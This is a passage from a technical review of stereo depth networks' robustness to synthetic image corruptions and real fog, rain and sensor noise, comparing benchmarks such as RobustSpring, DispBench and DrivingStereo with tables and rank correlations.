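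| LEAStereo (KITTI) | 2.6 px, 4.7% | 4.6 px, 7.7% | 15.6 px, 24.3% | 5.5 px, 7.2% | 11.0 px, 21.8% |
| GANet (KITTI) | 2.9 px, 5.3% | 4.3 px, 6.8% | 7.7 px, 12.9% | 6.1 px, 8.2% | 9.9 px, 18.3% |

Noise shifted predictions more than any other family of corruptions on every checkpoint except GANet's KITTI checkpoint, which was less stable under weather corruptions. Checkpoints also differed most under noise, where the predictions of LEAStereo's Scene Flow checkpoint moved more than ten times as far as those of GANet's KITTI checkpoint. Changes in brightness, contrast and saturation had small effects on every network except ACVNet, whose predictions moved by 6.9 pixels under the brightness corruption, compared with 1.3 to 2.5 pixels for the others.

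The average for weather obscures opposite weaknesses in RAFT-Stereo and ACVNet. Fog moved RAFT-Stereo's predictions by 1.6 pixels and ACVNet's by 17.7, while spatter (drops on the lens) moved RAFT-Stereo's by 27.2 and ACVNet's by 2.2. Of the two, RAFT-Stereo would suit a foggy harbour better and ACVNet a muddy farm track.

Oei and colleagues write that blur, especially zoom blur, severely affects all models. For the Scene Flow checkpoints, almost all of this effect comes from zoom blur, which changed the disparity by more than 1 pixel at about 60–65% of pixels, compared with 8–19% for each of the other four blurs. Without zoom blur, the mean change for these checkpoints was 1.3–2.5 pixels, in the same range as most of the colour results. Some of the change under zoom blur is a reasonable response to the enlarged copies of the image that it mixes in.

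Compression and distortion mostly caused small shifts. JPEG artefacts moved the disparity by more than 1 pixel at 55–68% of pixels, but only 5–15% counted as outliers under D1. Elastic distortion moved it by that much at 58–93% of pixels, with 4–11% counted as outliers. This fits DispBench's finding that digital corruptions do little harm, at least when harm is measured by average error, which noise can push towards 100 pixels. A shift of 2 pixels across most of the image would still be a serious loss for an application that needs precise depth at long range.

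### RAFT-Stereo in rain and snow

Oei and colleagues call RAFT-Stereo more resilient than the other models across most corruption groups, but say it struggles with noise, rain and snow. Ranked by mean absolute change, it was the most stable checkpoint under colour corruptions, but came third for blur and noise and last for quality and weather. Its ranking by share of outliers is closer to their description: first for colour, second for noise and weather, and third for blur and quality.

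The two measures differ most in rain. RAFT-Stereo's predictions moved by 79.4 pixels on average, three times as far as those of the next-worst checkpoint (26.5 pixels), but only 32.3% of its pixels became outliers, a smaller share than for the Scene Flow versions of LEAStereo and GANet. If a third of the pixels account for nearly all of the change, their predictions must have moved by about 240 pixels on average. The same calculation for pixelation gives more than 300 pixels.

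RAFT-Stereo's design probably allows these jumps. It compares each left pixel with every right pixel on the same row, and Spring's images are 1,920 pixels wide, so a false match can be very far from the true one. GANet, LEAStereo and ACVNet normally search only up to a preset maximum disparity, often 192 pixels, which limits their error. A robot's software could also limit RAFT-Stereo's errors by rejecting disparities that correspond to implausibly close objects. This would catch false matches whose disparity is too large, but it wouldn't restore the depth at those points.

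RAFT-Stereo's large score reflects a loss of accuracy as well as stability. Its clean error was 3.0 pixels, so by the triangle inequality its error in rain was roughly 76 to 82 pixels. ACVNet had a clean error of 1.5 pixels and its predictions moved by 12.9, so its error was between 11 and 14. In snow, RAFT-Stereo's predictions moved by 51.3 pixels and the next-worst checkpoint's by 20.5. A developer who chose RAFT-Stereo for outdoor use in winter because it was described as resilient would be using the checkpoint whose predictions changed most, on average, in both rain and snow.

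### Why random noise once seemed harmless

Noise of up to 0.02 left PSMNet, DeepPruner and AANet almost unharmed in the control experiment of Wong and colleagues, which seems to contradict these results. But RobustSpring's Gaussian noise was 23 times as strong as their Gaussian control. Their other control, uniform noise between −0.02 and 0.02, was stronger than the Gaussian one, with a standard deviation of

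0.02/√3 ≈ 0.0115

RobustSpring's noise level of 0.115 is still ten times that of the uniform noise. In an 8-bit image, the uniform noise changes a typical pixel by about 3 brightness steps, and RobustSpring's noise changes it by about 29. A change of 3 steps is small compared with the contrast of most edges, but a change of 29 can hide all but the strongest texture.

Training may also have contributed. The networks in the control experiment were trained and tested on KITTI images, while four of RobustSpring's six checkpoints were trained only on synthetic images. But even the KITTI checkpoints became unstable under RobustSpring's noise, so the difference in noise strength is probably the main reason. Neither study shows the noise level between 0.0115 and 0.115 at which a network starts to fail. A camera's noise rises as the light fades, so a developer would want to know that level to judge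 how dark it can get before the depth becomes unreliable.

Both results are also compatible with adversarial attacks being strong. An iterative attack limited to 0.02 made every scored pixel wrong on PSMNet and DeepPruner. RobustSpring's Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation almost six times that limit, turned 13% of pixels into outliers on the KITTI version of GANet, 24–25% on RAFT-Stereo and the KITTI version of LEAStereo, and 38–62% on the other three checkpoints.

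### The same architecture with different training

LEAStereo and GANet each appear twice in RobustSpring with different training data, so their scores show the effect of training data on a fixed architecture. The table gives the clean error, the change in predicted disparity under Gaussian noise, the range that the triangle inequality allows for the error on noisy images, and the share of pixels whose predicted disparity changed by more than 1 pixel under glass blur.

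| Checkpoint | Clean error | Change under Gaussian noise | Possible error under Gaussian noise | Changed by over 1 px under glass blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAStereo (Scene Flow) | 3.88 px | 80.89 px | 77.0–84.8 px | 11.56% |
| LEAStereo (KITTI) | 6.15 px | 15.23 px | 9.1–21.4 px | 70.01% |
| GANet (Scene Flow) | 4.59 px | 33.35 px | 28.8–37.9 px | 19.42% |
| GANet (KITTI) | 5.29 px | 7.90 px | 2.6–13.2 px | 71.45% |

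The KITTI checkpoints were less accurate on clean Spring images but far more accurate on noisy ones. The error ranges for each pair don't overlap, so this holds wherever the true errors lie within those ranges. Under noise, the choice of training data mattered about as much as the choice of architecture. Averaged over the four kinds of noise, training on KITTI reduced the change in LEAStereo's predictions by 81% and in GANet's by 76%. Among the four architectures trained on Scene Flow, the most stable one's predictions changed 78% less than the least stable one's.

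The KITTI checkpoints may handle noise better because they learned to match photographs with real sensor noise, which rendered images usually lack. Training on street scenes may also narrow the range of disparities a network tends to predict, which would make its errors smaller. That can't fully explain the improvement, because the share of outliers also fell, from 63% to 24% for LEAStereo and from 44% to 13% for GANet. Training on Scene Flow images with added noise would help separate the two explanations.

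Under glass blur, by contrast, the KITTI checkpoints' estimates moved by more than 1 pixel across about 70% of the image, compared with 12–19% for the Scene Flow checkpoints. Few of these shifts were large, since only 5–6% of pixels became outliers. Training on KITTI therefore protected the networks against large errors under noise but made small shifts more common under blur.

DispBench can't separate the effects of training from those of design, because it used checkpoints that each network's developers had trained with their own methods. STTR's larger errors on KITTI may therefore come from its training, its transformer or both.

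### Whether accuracy predicts stability

RobustSpring's table can also be used to test whether accurate stereo models are more stable. Oei and colleagues plot this relationship only for optical flow, so the correlations below are new calculations from their published numbers. The table lists each checkpoint's clean error and its median stability score over the twenty corruptions, using all three of the benchmark's metrics.

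| Checkpoint | Over 1 px: clean, median | D1: clean, median | Mean absolute: clean, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACVNet (Scene Flow) | 14.77%, 37.21% | 5.35%, 9.60% | 1.52 px, 8.16 px |
| RAFT-Stereo (Scene Flow) | 15.27%, 40.30% | 5.35%, 6.23% | 3.02 px, 7.38 px |
| LEAStereo (Scene Flow) | 19.89%, 36.81% | 9.19%, 10.51% | 3.88 px, 6.83 px |
| GANet (Scene Flow) | 23.22%, 46.64% | 10.39%, 9.93% | 4.59 px, 6.40 px |
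| GANet (KITTI) | 27.91%, 48.53% | 11.56%, 11.58% | 5.29 px, 6.92 px |
| LEAStereo (KITTI) | 47.50%, 55.58% | 17.16%, 10.90% | 6.15 px, 7.55 px |
| **Rank correlation** | **0.83** | **0.87** | **−0.26** |

A rank correlation compares two orderings. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. For n checkpoints without ties, the formula is

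ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a checkpoint's two ranks. On the 1-pixel rate, ACVNet is first for accuracy and second for stability, RAFT-Stereo is second and third, and LEAStereo's Scene Flow checkpoint is third and first. The other three have the same rank in both orders. The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/210 = 0.83.

Accurate models are clearly more stable by the two outlier rates but slightly less stable by mean absolute change. The models rank in the same order by clean error in all three columns, apart from a tie on D1, so the disagreement comes entirely from the stability scores.

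Most of the disagreement between the two measures comes from ACVNet. Under a typical corruption, relatively few of its pixels change, so it scores well on the 1-pixel rate. But the pixels that do change often move a long way. In fog, 12% of them became outliers, with an average jump of well over 100 pixels. The size of these jumps raises the mean but not the outlier rate, which counts each outlier once. ACVNet therefore has the highest median change, even though it also has the lowest clean error.

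The correlation of −0.26 is weak evidence of a trade-off. The median changes range only from 6.4 to 8.2 pixels, so small differences determine their order, whereas the clean errors differ by a factor of four. The result also depends on using the median. Averaging over all corruptions instead gives correlations of 0.89 on the 1-pixel rate, −0.20 on D1 and −0.71 on the mean absolute change. Noise dominates these averages (75% of the total for LEAStereo's Scene Flow checkpoint), which favours the KITTI checkpoints despite their higher clean errors.

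Six checkpoints are too few to establish whether more accurate models are more stable. If accuracy and stability were unrelated, 21 of the 720 possible orders, or 3%, would give a correlation of at least 0.83. That calculation treats the checkpoints as independent, although they come from only four architectures. Without the two KITTI checkpoints, the correlation on the 1-pixel rate falls from 0.83 to 0.40. The correlation on the mean absolute change becomes −1, which means that ranking the four remaining networks by stability reverses their ranking by accuracy.

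"Accurate" here also means accurate on Spring. The KITTI checkpoints have high clean errors partly because an animated film looks very different from the streets they were trained on. On KITTI images, they would probably be the more accurate versions of their architectures, so the versions that are more stable under noise would also be more accurate. A correlation measured on one dataset reflects both the quality of a network and how well its training suits the test images.

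The scene flow models tested in RobustSpring are an extreme case of being stable but inaccurate. M-FUSE and RAFT-3D estimate how visible points move and what disparity they will have in the next frame. Averaged over all corruptions, these disparities changed by only 0.29 pixels for M-FUSE and 0.14 for RAFT-3D, but their errors on clean images were 7.1 and 8.1 pixels. RAFT-3D's estimates were off by more than 1 pixel at 57% of pixels on clean images, while corruption changed them by more than 1 pixel at only 3% of pixels.

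M-FUSE's low score is surprising because M-FUSE starts from the disparities of LEAStereo's Scene Flow checkpoint. Gaussian noise moved LEAStereo's predictions by 81 pixels but M-FUSE's by only 0.41. Oei and colleagues suggest that consistency over time may help. M-FUSE may also have received disparities computed from the clean images, in which case its score would not reflect how the whole system responds to noise.

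### Newer networks, optical flow and attacks

DispBench provides only weak evidence that newer models are less robust, although Agnihotri and colleagues draw that conclusion from it. Their reference list dates both CFNet and STTR to 2021, so any difference in robustness between those two must have a cause other than age, such as STTR's transformer or how the models were trained.

RobustSpring's four Scene Flow checkpoints date from 2019 to 2022, and each newer network has a lower clean error. Each newer network is also less stable by the median of the mean absolute change, which is 6.4 pixels for GANet (2019), 6.8 for LEAStereo (2020), 7.4 for RAFT-Stereo (2021) and 8.2 for ACVNet (2022). This agrees with the claim from DispBench, which also uses a mean error. However, the two newer networks are more stable by the average share of pixels that change by more than 1 pixel, which is 33% and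 37% for them and 41% and 45% for the two older ones. Because the newer networks are also more accurate, these results can't separate the effect of age from that of accuracy.

RobustSpring's optical-flow results, which cover nine networks, are more consistent. Oei and colleagues report that accurate flow networks tend to be more robust, though the trend is weak and nonlinear. Calculated from their table, the rank correlation between clean EPE and the stability score is 0.78, using either the average or the median. Leaving out SEA-RAFT, which may have been trained on Spring, lowers it to 0.69.

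The relationship disappears under noise alone, where the correlation is −0.12. SPyNet had the highest clean error of the nine models but was the third most stable under noise. Oei and colleagues suggest that accurate networks rely on fine detail, which noise destroys. In rain and snow, they found that errors stay near the particles in accurate networks but spread across the background in less accurate ones. These weather scores dominate the average and produce most of the overall trend.

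The stereo models don't clearly follow the same pattern. Across the six stereo checkpoints, the correlation between clean error and the average weather score is 0.70 when the score uses D1 and −0.54 when it uses mean absolute change, largely because RAFT-Stereo has a low clean error but very large jumps in rain and snow.

The flow results also don't suggest that transformers are generally weak in bad weather. Rain changed the estimates of two transformer-based networks, GMFlow and FlowFormer, the least on average, by 8.6 and 11.1 pixels, compared with 42.4 for RAFT, the flow network on which RAFT-Stereo is based. However, rain changed GMFlow's estimates by more than 1 pixel at 64% of pixels, one of the highest shares. GMFlow makes many small errors in rain and few large ones, the opposite of RAFT-Stereo.

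Results under corruption also don't carry over to attacks. Oei and colleagues contrast their flow results with an earlier study of adversarial attacks, which found that more accurate flow networks were clearly less robust. When Wong and colleagues attacked stereo networks, AANet was both accurate and the most robust, while DeepPruner, slightly more accurate, failed completely under the iterative attack. Three networks are too few to establish a trend, but the results show that two networks with nearly the same clean error can respond very differently to an attack.

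### Recent zero-shot models

The published stereo results of DispBench and RobustSpring include no networks newer than 2022, so they leave out the later models that combine matching with monocular depth priors. *FoundationStereo* (2025), which introduces one of these models, claims strong robustness across domains. Robustness here means accuracy on new datasets without fine-tuning, which does not guarantee accuracy under noise or fog.

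A monocular prior could help with corruptions. Noise that differs between the two images disrupts matching, but the overall layout of a street may remain recognisable in each image alone, and the network could fall back on it. This helps only if the part of the network that supplies the prior still works on the degraded image, and it may not. *RobuSTereo* (2025), which presents a stereo method for bad weather, reports that DINOv2, a widely used vision foundation model, extracted visibly noisy features from images taken in adverse weather, and that this affected the subsequent matching.

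*M3D-Stereo* (2026) gives a direct example of such a failure. It introduces a dataset for restoring degraded stereo images, with several types of degradation at six levels, and runs a pretrained FoundationStereo model on some of them. The resulting depth map was severely distorted, with the background almost impossible to make out. Restoring the images first with a network called PSIDNet improved the depth map considerably.

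This shows that a strong zero-shot model can fail on badly degraded images, but not how often this happens or whether the model is more robust than older networks. The comparison relies on example depth maps, and a fair test would run RAFT-Stereo or GANet on the same images. Restoration may also help less with unfamiliar degradations, because the restoration networks in *M3D-Stereo* were trained on images from the same dataset.

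Other developers test zero-shot models on photographs taken in bad weather instead of on synthetic corruptions. *Lite Any Stereo* (2025), for example, uses 500 driving frames for each of four weather conditions. It also reports that adding low-quality or specialised data late in training can reduce zero-shot accuracy. If that applies to corrupted images too, mixing more noisy photographs into the training set could reduce accuracy elsewhere, much as training on KITTI made LEAStereo and GANet more stable under noise but less accurate on clean film frames. RobustSpring's stability score needs no ground truth, so running zero-shot models on its public images would show whether their priors help under noise.

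## Whether synthetic corruptions predict performance in real weather and sensor noise

Scores on corrupted images help someone choose a stereo network for a car only if the networks that score well also do well in real fog, rain and darkness. In *DispBench*, Agnihotri and colleagues argue that corrupted photographs can stand in for real weather but corrupted computer-generated scenes can't.

### The argument in DispBench

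In semantic segmentation, models' scores on artificially corrupted street photographs correlate with their scores on photographs taken in real bad weather. Agnihotri and colleagues infer from this that corrupted photographs are a good proxy for the real world. In stereo, they find that errors on corrupted images from the synthetic FlyingThings3D dataset don't correlate with errors on corrupted KITTI photographs. They conclude that corruptions on synthetic scenes are no proxy for the real world, and that this "eliminates the possibility" of using driving simulators such as CARLA.

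The segmentation evidence comes from a separate study with the same lead author, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025). It tested models trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs. Each model's accuracy was measured on Cityscapes images with the fifteen common corruptions at severity 3, and on ACDC, a set of images of similar streets in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. The table gives the Pearson correlation between the two accuracies across models, which is 1 if they rise together along a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

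| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all fifteen | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The overall correlation means the synthetic scores account for about 58% of the variation in the real ones (0.759²). Some of this is probably due to general model quality, since a model that segments clean streets well will tend to do better on both sets. Comparing this correlation with the one between clean Cityscapes scores and ACDC scores would show how much the corruptions improve the prediction.

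Results for individual conditions range from good to poor. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. The value for night is low, which is unsurprising because the brightness corruption makes images lighter. None of the fifteen corruptions corresponds to rain.

None of these models estimates depth. The appendix to *DispBench* calls it "a safe assumption" that the correlation also holds for optical flow, and gives no separate reason for stereo. A segmentation model needs only one image, so implausible disparities in synthetic snow don't affect it.

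### From two networks to all simulators

The stereo evidence comes from two networks, GWCNet and STTR. Agnihotri and colleagues tested the FlyingThings3D checkpoints on corrupted FlyingThings3D images and the KITTI checkpoints on corrupted KITTI images, then plotted one set of errors against the other. Each severity level therefore has only two points, which can show at most whether the networks' ranking changes between datasets. The weights differ as well as the images, so a difference in results may come from how the developers fine-tuned each network for KITTI. Under weather corruptions, STTR had larger errors than GWCNet on both datasets.

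Even if both findings were correct for stereo, the conclusion wouldn't follow. Let A be the scores on corrupted synthetic scenes, B the scores on corrupted photographs and C the scores in real weather. If we know how strongly B correlates with A and with C, the correlation between A and C can still lie anywhere in the range

r_AB · r_BC ± √((1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_BC²))

If A and B are uncorrelated, and B and C have the segmentation correlation of 0.759, the correlation between A and C can be anywhere from −0.65 to 0.65. Scores on corrupted synthetic scenes could therefore predict scores in real weather almost as well as scores on corrupted photographs do, even if the synthetic and photographic scores were uncorrelated.

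The conclusion about simulators has even less support, because no experiment in *DispBench* used one. A driving simulator renders streets instead of the flying objects in FlyingThings3D, and its fog can thicken with distance. *StereoCarla* (2025), a stereo dataset built with CARLA, varies the weather, the lighting and the distance between the cameras to help networks cope with new scenes. Whether errors in simulated rain predict errors in real rain is still an open question, and experiments on FlyingThings3D can't answer it.

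### Noisy frames from a real camera

Oei and colleagues compared their own benchmark with real sensor noise. They estimated the noise in KITTI 2015 training images and selected the noisiest 10%, which is 20 frames. These frames have no clean versions, so a stability score is impossible. As a substitute, Oei and colleagues used the difference in error between noisy and other frames:

(error on noisy frames − error on other frames) / clean error

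A network with an error of 2 pixels on ordinary frames and 2.5 pixels on noisy ones would score 0.25. Networks that were relatively robust on the noisy frames were generally also relatively robust to RobustSpring's synthetic noise.

The only outlier was FlowFormer, which did better on KITTI than its RobustSpring score suggested. Oei and colleagues suspect this is because it has a large capacity for memorising and had seen KITTI during training. Exposure to KITTI can't be the whole explanation, because their checkpoint list shows that MS-RAFT+ had also trained on KITTI 2015.

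The real noise was much weaker than the synthetic noise. The noise estimates for the 20 frames range from 2.41 to 3.54, presumably in 8-bit brightness steps, compared with about 29 for RobustSpring's Gaussian noise. Noise of about 3 steps barely affected the stereo networks that Wong and colleagues tested. The differences in error on the noisy frames may therefore be due more to the scenes than to the noise. Ten of the frames are numbered 60 to 69, so they may come from the same drive.

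Oei and colleagues conclude that their "robustness results translate to real-world performance". Their check supports this only for optical flow under noise, and it included no stereo networks. It doesn't show, for instance, whether LEAStereo's Scene Flow checkpoint, which was very unstable under synthetic noise, would also do badly with a real camera in poor light. The 20 frames have ground-truth disparities, so researchers could repeat the check with stereo networks. They would have to leave out checkpoints trained on the same frames and would need darker, noisier recordings to test noise as strong as RobustSpring's.

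### Real stereo images in bad weather

Stereo datasets with real corruptions and ground truth already existed when *DispBench* appeared, although Agnihotri and colleagues justified its reliance on synthetic corruptions by stating that none was available. *DrivingStereo* (2019) contains over 180,000 images from real roads, and researchers use its sunny, cloudy, foggy and rainy subsets to test stereo networks. SeeingThroughFog (2020) covers snow, rain and fog in northern Europe. *SID* (El-Shair, Abu-raddaha and colleagues, 2024) added recordings from a ZED stereo camera on a car in a wide range of weather and lighting.

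The difficulty is the quality of the ground truth. Yang, Song and colleagues produced DrivingStereo's disparities by combining LiDAR points from several frames and filtering them with the help of a model. SeeingThroughFog uses only LiDAR. In fog or rain, water droplets can reflect the laser pulse before it reaches an object. Suppose a car is 39 m away, but the pulse returns from fog at 10 m. With KITTI's cameras, the label would be 39 pixels instead of 10, and a network that predicted the correct disparity would be scored as having a 29-pixel error.

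Filtering removes some false points but can introduce another bias. If the filter discards LiDAR points that disagree with a stereo model's estimate, it may also discard correct points where stereo matching fails. The remaining labels would then cover the easier parts of the scene, making the measured error too low. The error measured on such datasets can therefore be too high or too low, especially in dense fog.

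### Ground truth measured before the fog

A weather chamber avoids this problem, because researchers can measure the scene in clear air and then add the weather. Walz, Ramazzina and colleagues (2025) used a 200 m chamber in Japan for *A Multi-Modal Benchmark for Long-Range Depth Evaluation in Adverse Weather Conditions*. They set up cars, mannequins and lost cargo, and scanned them from several positions with a surveying laser accurate to a few millimetres. Each scan took about five minutes, so everything in the scene had to stay still.

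They then filled the chamber with fog, at visibilities between 20 and 200 m, or turned on sprinklers that delivered 30, 50 or 80 mm of rain per hour. An earlier fog-chamber benchmark also had detailed ground truth, but its range ended at 30 m.

Walz and colleagues fine-tuned and tested a pretrained model for one method of each kind. They ran the stereo method, CREStereo, on two pairs of cameras. One pair had ordinary colour cameras 23 cm apart. The other had RCCB cameras 76 cm apart, which use clear filters instead of green ones to collect more light. The table gives the mean absolute depth error in metres.

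| Method | Clear, day | Rain, day | Fog, day | Clear, night | Rain, night | Fog, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereo, colour cameras | 5.1 | 8.3 | 16.0 | 5.1 | 10.4 | 19.5 |
| Stereo, RCCB cameras | 4.6 | 5.3 | 15.2 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 19.6 |
| Single RCCB image | 6.0 | 13.9 | 12.8 | 7.1 | 16.4 | 12.6 |
| LiDAR with colour image | 2.8 | 11.3 | 36.1 | 2.7 | 12.0 | 35.8 |

The LiDAR method, which uses a colour image to fill the gaps between laser points, had the smallest error in clear air but by far the largest in fog. Part of the error in fog may come from the network that fills the gaps, but the result shows how unreliable a LiDAR-based reference can become. Stereo also degraded badly in fog, though less than LiDAR.

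In daytime rain, the same stereo method's error rose by 62% with the colour cameras and by 14% with the RCCB cameras. The RCCB pair has a wider baseline, more pixels and better sensitivity, so we can't tell from this experiment what caused the gap. A benchmark that corrupts images from one fixed pair of cameras can't measure the effect of any of these differences.

In fog, the depth estimate from a single RCCB image was more accurate on average than the estimate from both images, although it was less accurate in clear air. This gives some support to the idea that a monocular prior could help a stereo network when matching fails. The advantage didn't hold in rain, where the single-image method was much worse.

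The chamber would also allow a direct test of synthetic fog. Walz and colleagues and RobustSpring's fog formula both define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the light from a surface remains. Researchers could therefore apply the formula to the clear images, using the measured depth and a visibility of 40 m, and compare a network's errors with those in real fog of that density. The formula might fit worse at night because it adds light from a bright sky. Stereo errors in real fog were also higher at night than by day.

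### Errors on real roads

*RobuSTereo* makes the widest comparison of stereo networks in real weather and also introduces a network of the same name. The table gives D1 on DrivingStereo for nine of the fourteen networks compared. Stereo Anything, LightStereo and MonSter are recent zero-shot models trained on mixtures of synthetic and real images.

| Network | Training data | Sunny | Cloudy | Foggy | Rainy |
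|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | Scene Flow | 27.5% | 31.0% | 58.0% | 50.9% |
| GWCNet | Scene Flow | 23.9% | 30.0% | 43.9% | 48.9% |
| CFNet | Scene Flow | 15.1% | 23.3% | 25.9% | 23.6% |
| NMRF | Scene Flow | 3.7% | 3.2% | 4.3% | 12.1% |
| Selective-IGEV | Scene Flow | 4.3% | 4.8% | 13.7% | 5.4% |
| Stereo Anything | Mixed | 3.0% | 2.3% | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| LightStereo | Mixed | 3.6% | 3.0% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
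| MonSter | Mixed | 3.5% | 3.2% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| RobuSTereo | Generated weather | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 1.9% |

Networks that were accurate in sunshine were generally accurate in rain and fog too. Across the thirteen networks other than RobuSTereo, the rank correlation between D1 on sunny images and D1 on rainy images is 0.94, the same as for foggy images. Much of this correlation comes from the large gap between older and newer networks. Among the seven most accurate in sunshine, it falls to 0.64 for both conditions. NMRF was the best of those seven in fog and the worst in rain, while Selective-IGEV was the worst in fog and the fourth best in rain.

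The zero-shot models had errors of around 5% in both rain and fog, so none had a weakness as pronounced as those two. Mixed training data may explain this, but the models also differ in design. The subsets show different streets, so the gap between sunny and rainy results isn't due only to the weather.

SeeingThroughFog was much harder. In rain, Stereo Anything had a D1 of 22.0% and LightStereo 24.8%, over four times their values on DrivingStereo. In snow they reached 28.7% and 30.1%, and in dense fog 27.3% and 31.1%. RobuSTereo, which was designed for bad weather, still had a D1 of 15.7% in rain, 23.4% in snow and 20.1% in dense fog. Some of these failures may be errors in the LiDAR labels.

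### Training on generated weather

RobuSTereo creates training images that have both bad weather and accurate disparities. It starts from KITTI and Virtual KITTI, a computer-generated counterpart of KITTI. A language model describes how each scene might look in rain, fog or snow, with keywords such as "wet pavement" and "reflections", and an image generator, Stable Diffusion, redraws the scene to match. A depth map from a monocular network keeps the layout unchanged, so the original disparities remain valid.

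An image generator may add different details to the left and right views, which destroys photometric consistency. The generation process therefore merged patches with similar appearance and disparity, so that both views received the same content. StereoBase, an existing network, had an average D1 of 2.1% on DrivingStereo when trained on images generated with this step and 6.0% when trained on images generated without it. Training on Scene Flow also gave 6.0%.

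The table gives D1 on DrivingStereo for three existing networks with different training data. This separates the effect of the generated weather from that of the underlying KITTI photographs.

| Network and condition | Scene Flow | Virtual KITTI | KITTI | Generated weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet, sunny | 27.5% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 3.3% |
| PSMNet, foggy | 58.0% | 8.4% | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| PSMNet, rainy | 50.9% | 9.0% | 6.1% | 4.7% |
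| IGEV, sunny | 5.1% | 3.7% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| IGEV, foggy | 6.6% | 5.5% | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| IGEV, rainy | 11.0% | 7.5% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| StereoBase, sunny | 5.0% | 4.0% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| StereoBase, foggy | 6.0% | 6.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| StereoBase, rainy | 8.6% | 6.9% | 2.9% | 2.2% |

Most of the improvement over training on Scene Flow came from KITTI itself. After training on KITTI, PSMNet, a network from 2018, had nearly the same errors in rain and fog as the zero-shot model MonSter. Training on generated weather reduced the error in rain by a further 22–29%, but it made little difference in fog and slightly increased IGEV's error there.

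RobuSTereo attributes many errors in rain to wet roads, which act as mirrors. A reflection has the disparity of the reflected object, so a network that matches it correctly will place the road surface too far away. This may be why training on generated images with reflections helps in rain. Training can't restore texture that fog has removed from the image.

The full RobuSTereo network also has a new feature extractor, which combines a convolutional network with a transformer that removes noise from features. This extractor lowered the average D1 from 2.1% to 1.6%. The comparison with the zero-shot models favours RobuSTereo, because its training images derive from KITTI's street images and the test images also show streets.

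Training on Virtual KITTI, whose rendered images include simulated weather, produced lower errors in real rain than training on Scene Flow for all three networks. This is evidence against rejecting simulators altogether, though it doesn't prove that tests in simulated weather rank networks correctly.

### Whether the rankings agree

The studies share too few networks for a proper comparison of their rankings. *RobuSTereo* tested none of *RobustSpring*'s stereo networks, and only two of its networks, GWCNet and CFNet, appear in *DispBench*. CFNet was more accurate than GWCNet in all four conditions on DrivingStereo, but the text of *DispBench* doesn't rank the two. STTR, which did badly under synthetic weather, is missing from the real-weather comparison.

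RobustSpring and DrivingStereo allow a looser comparison of the effect of training data. In RobustSpring, training on KITTI instead of Scene Flow made LEAStereo and GANet far more stable under noise, but under weather corruptions it reduced the share of outliers only for GANet. On DrivingStereo, KITTI training lowered the errors of all three networks in every condition, including sunshine, so the relative effect of weather changed much less. IGEV's D1 was 2.2 times as high in rain as in sunshine after training on Scene Flow and 2.4 times as high after training on KITTI. The ratio fell only from 1.9 to 1.6 for PSMNet and from 1.7 to 1.5 for StereoBase. Both sets of results suggest that training on street photographs taken in good weather improves accuracy on streets more than it reduces sensitivity to weather.

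Synthetic rain also changes the image differently from real rain. RobustSpring adds falling drops but doesn't mention wet, reflective ground, and a network could handle falling drops well and still misjudge a wet road. The synthetic rain moved RAFT-Stereo's predictions by 79 pixels on average, while IGEV, which builds on RAFT-Stereo's iterative scheme, had an EPE of only 1.9 pixels in real rain on DrivingStereo. This doesn't prove that the synthetic rain is too severe, because the networks, images and measures differ.

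Model rankings can differ between two sets of real images. In rain on DrivingStereo, LightStereo had a lower D1 than Stereo Anything, while on SeeingThroughFog the order was reversed. LightStereo had the lower EPE on both. If the ranking in real rain depends on the recordings and the metric, there is no single ranking for a synthetic benchmark to match. Running RobustSpring's six stereo checkpoints on both datasets would show how closely the synthetic and real rankings agree, and whether they differ more than the two real rankings do.
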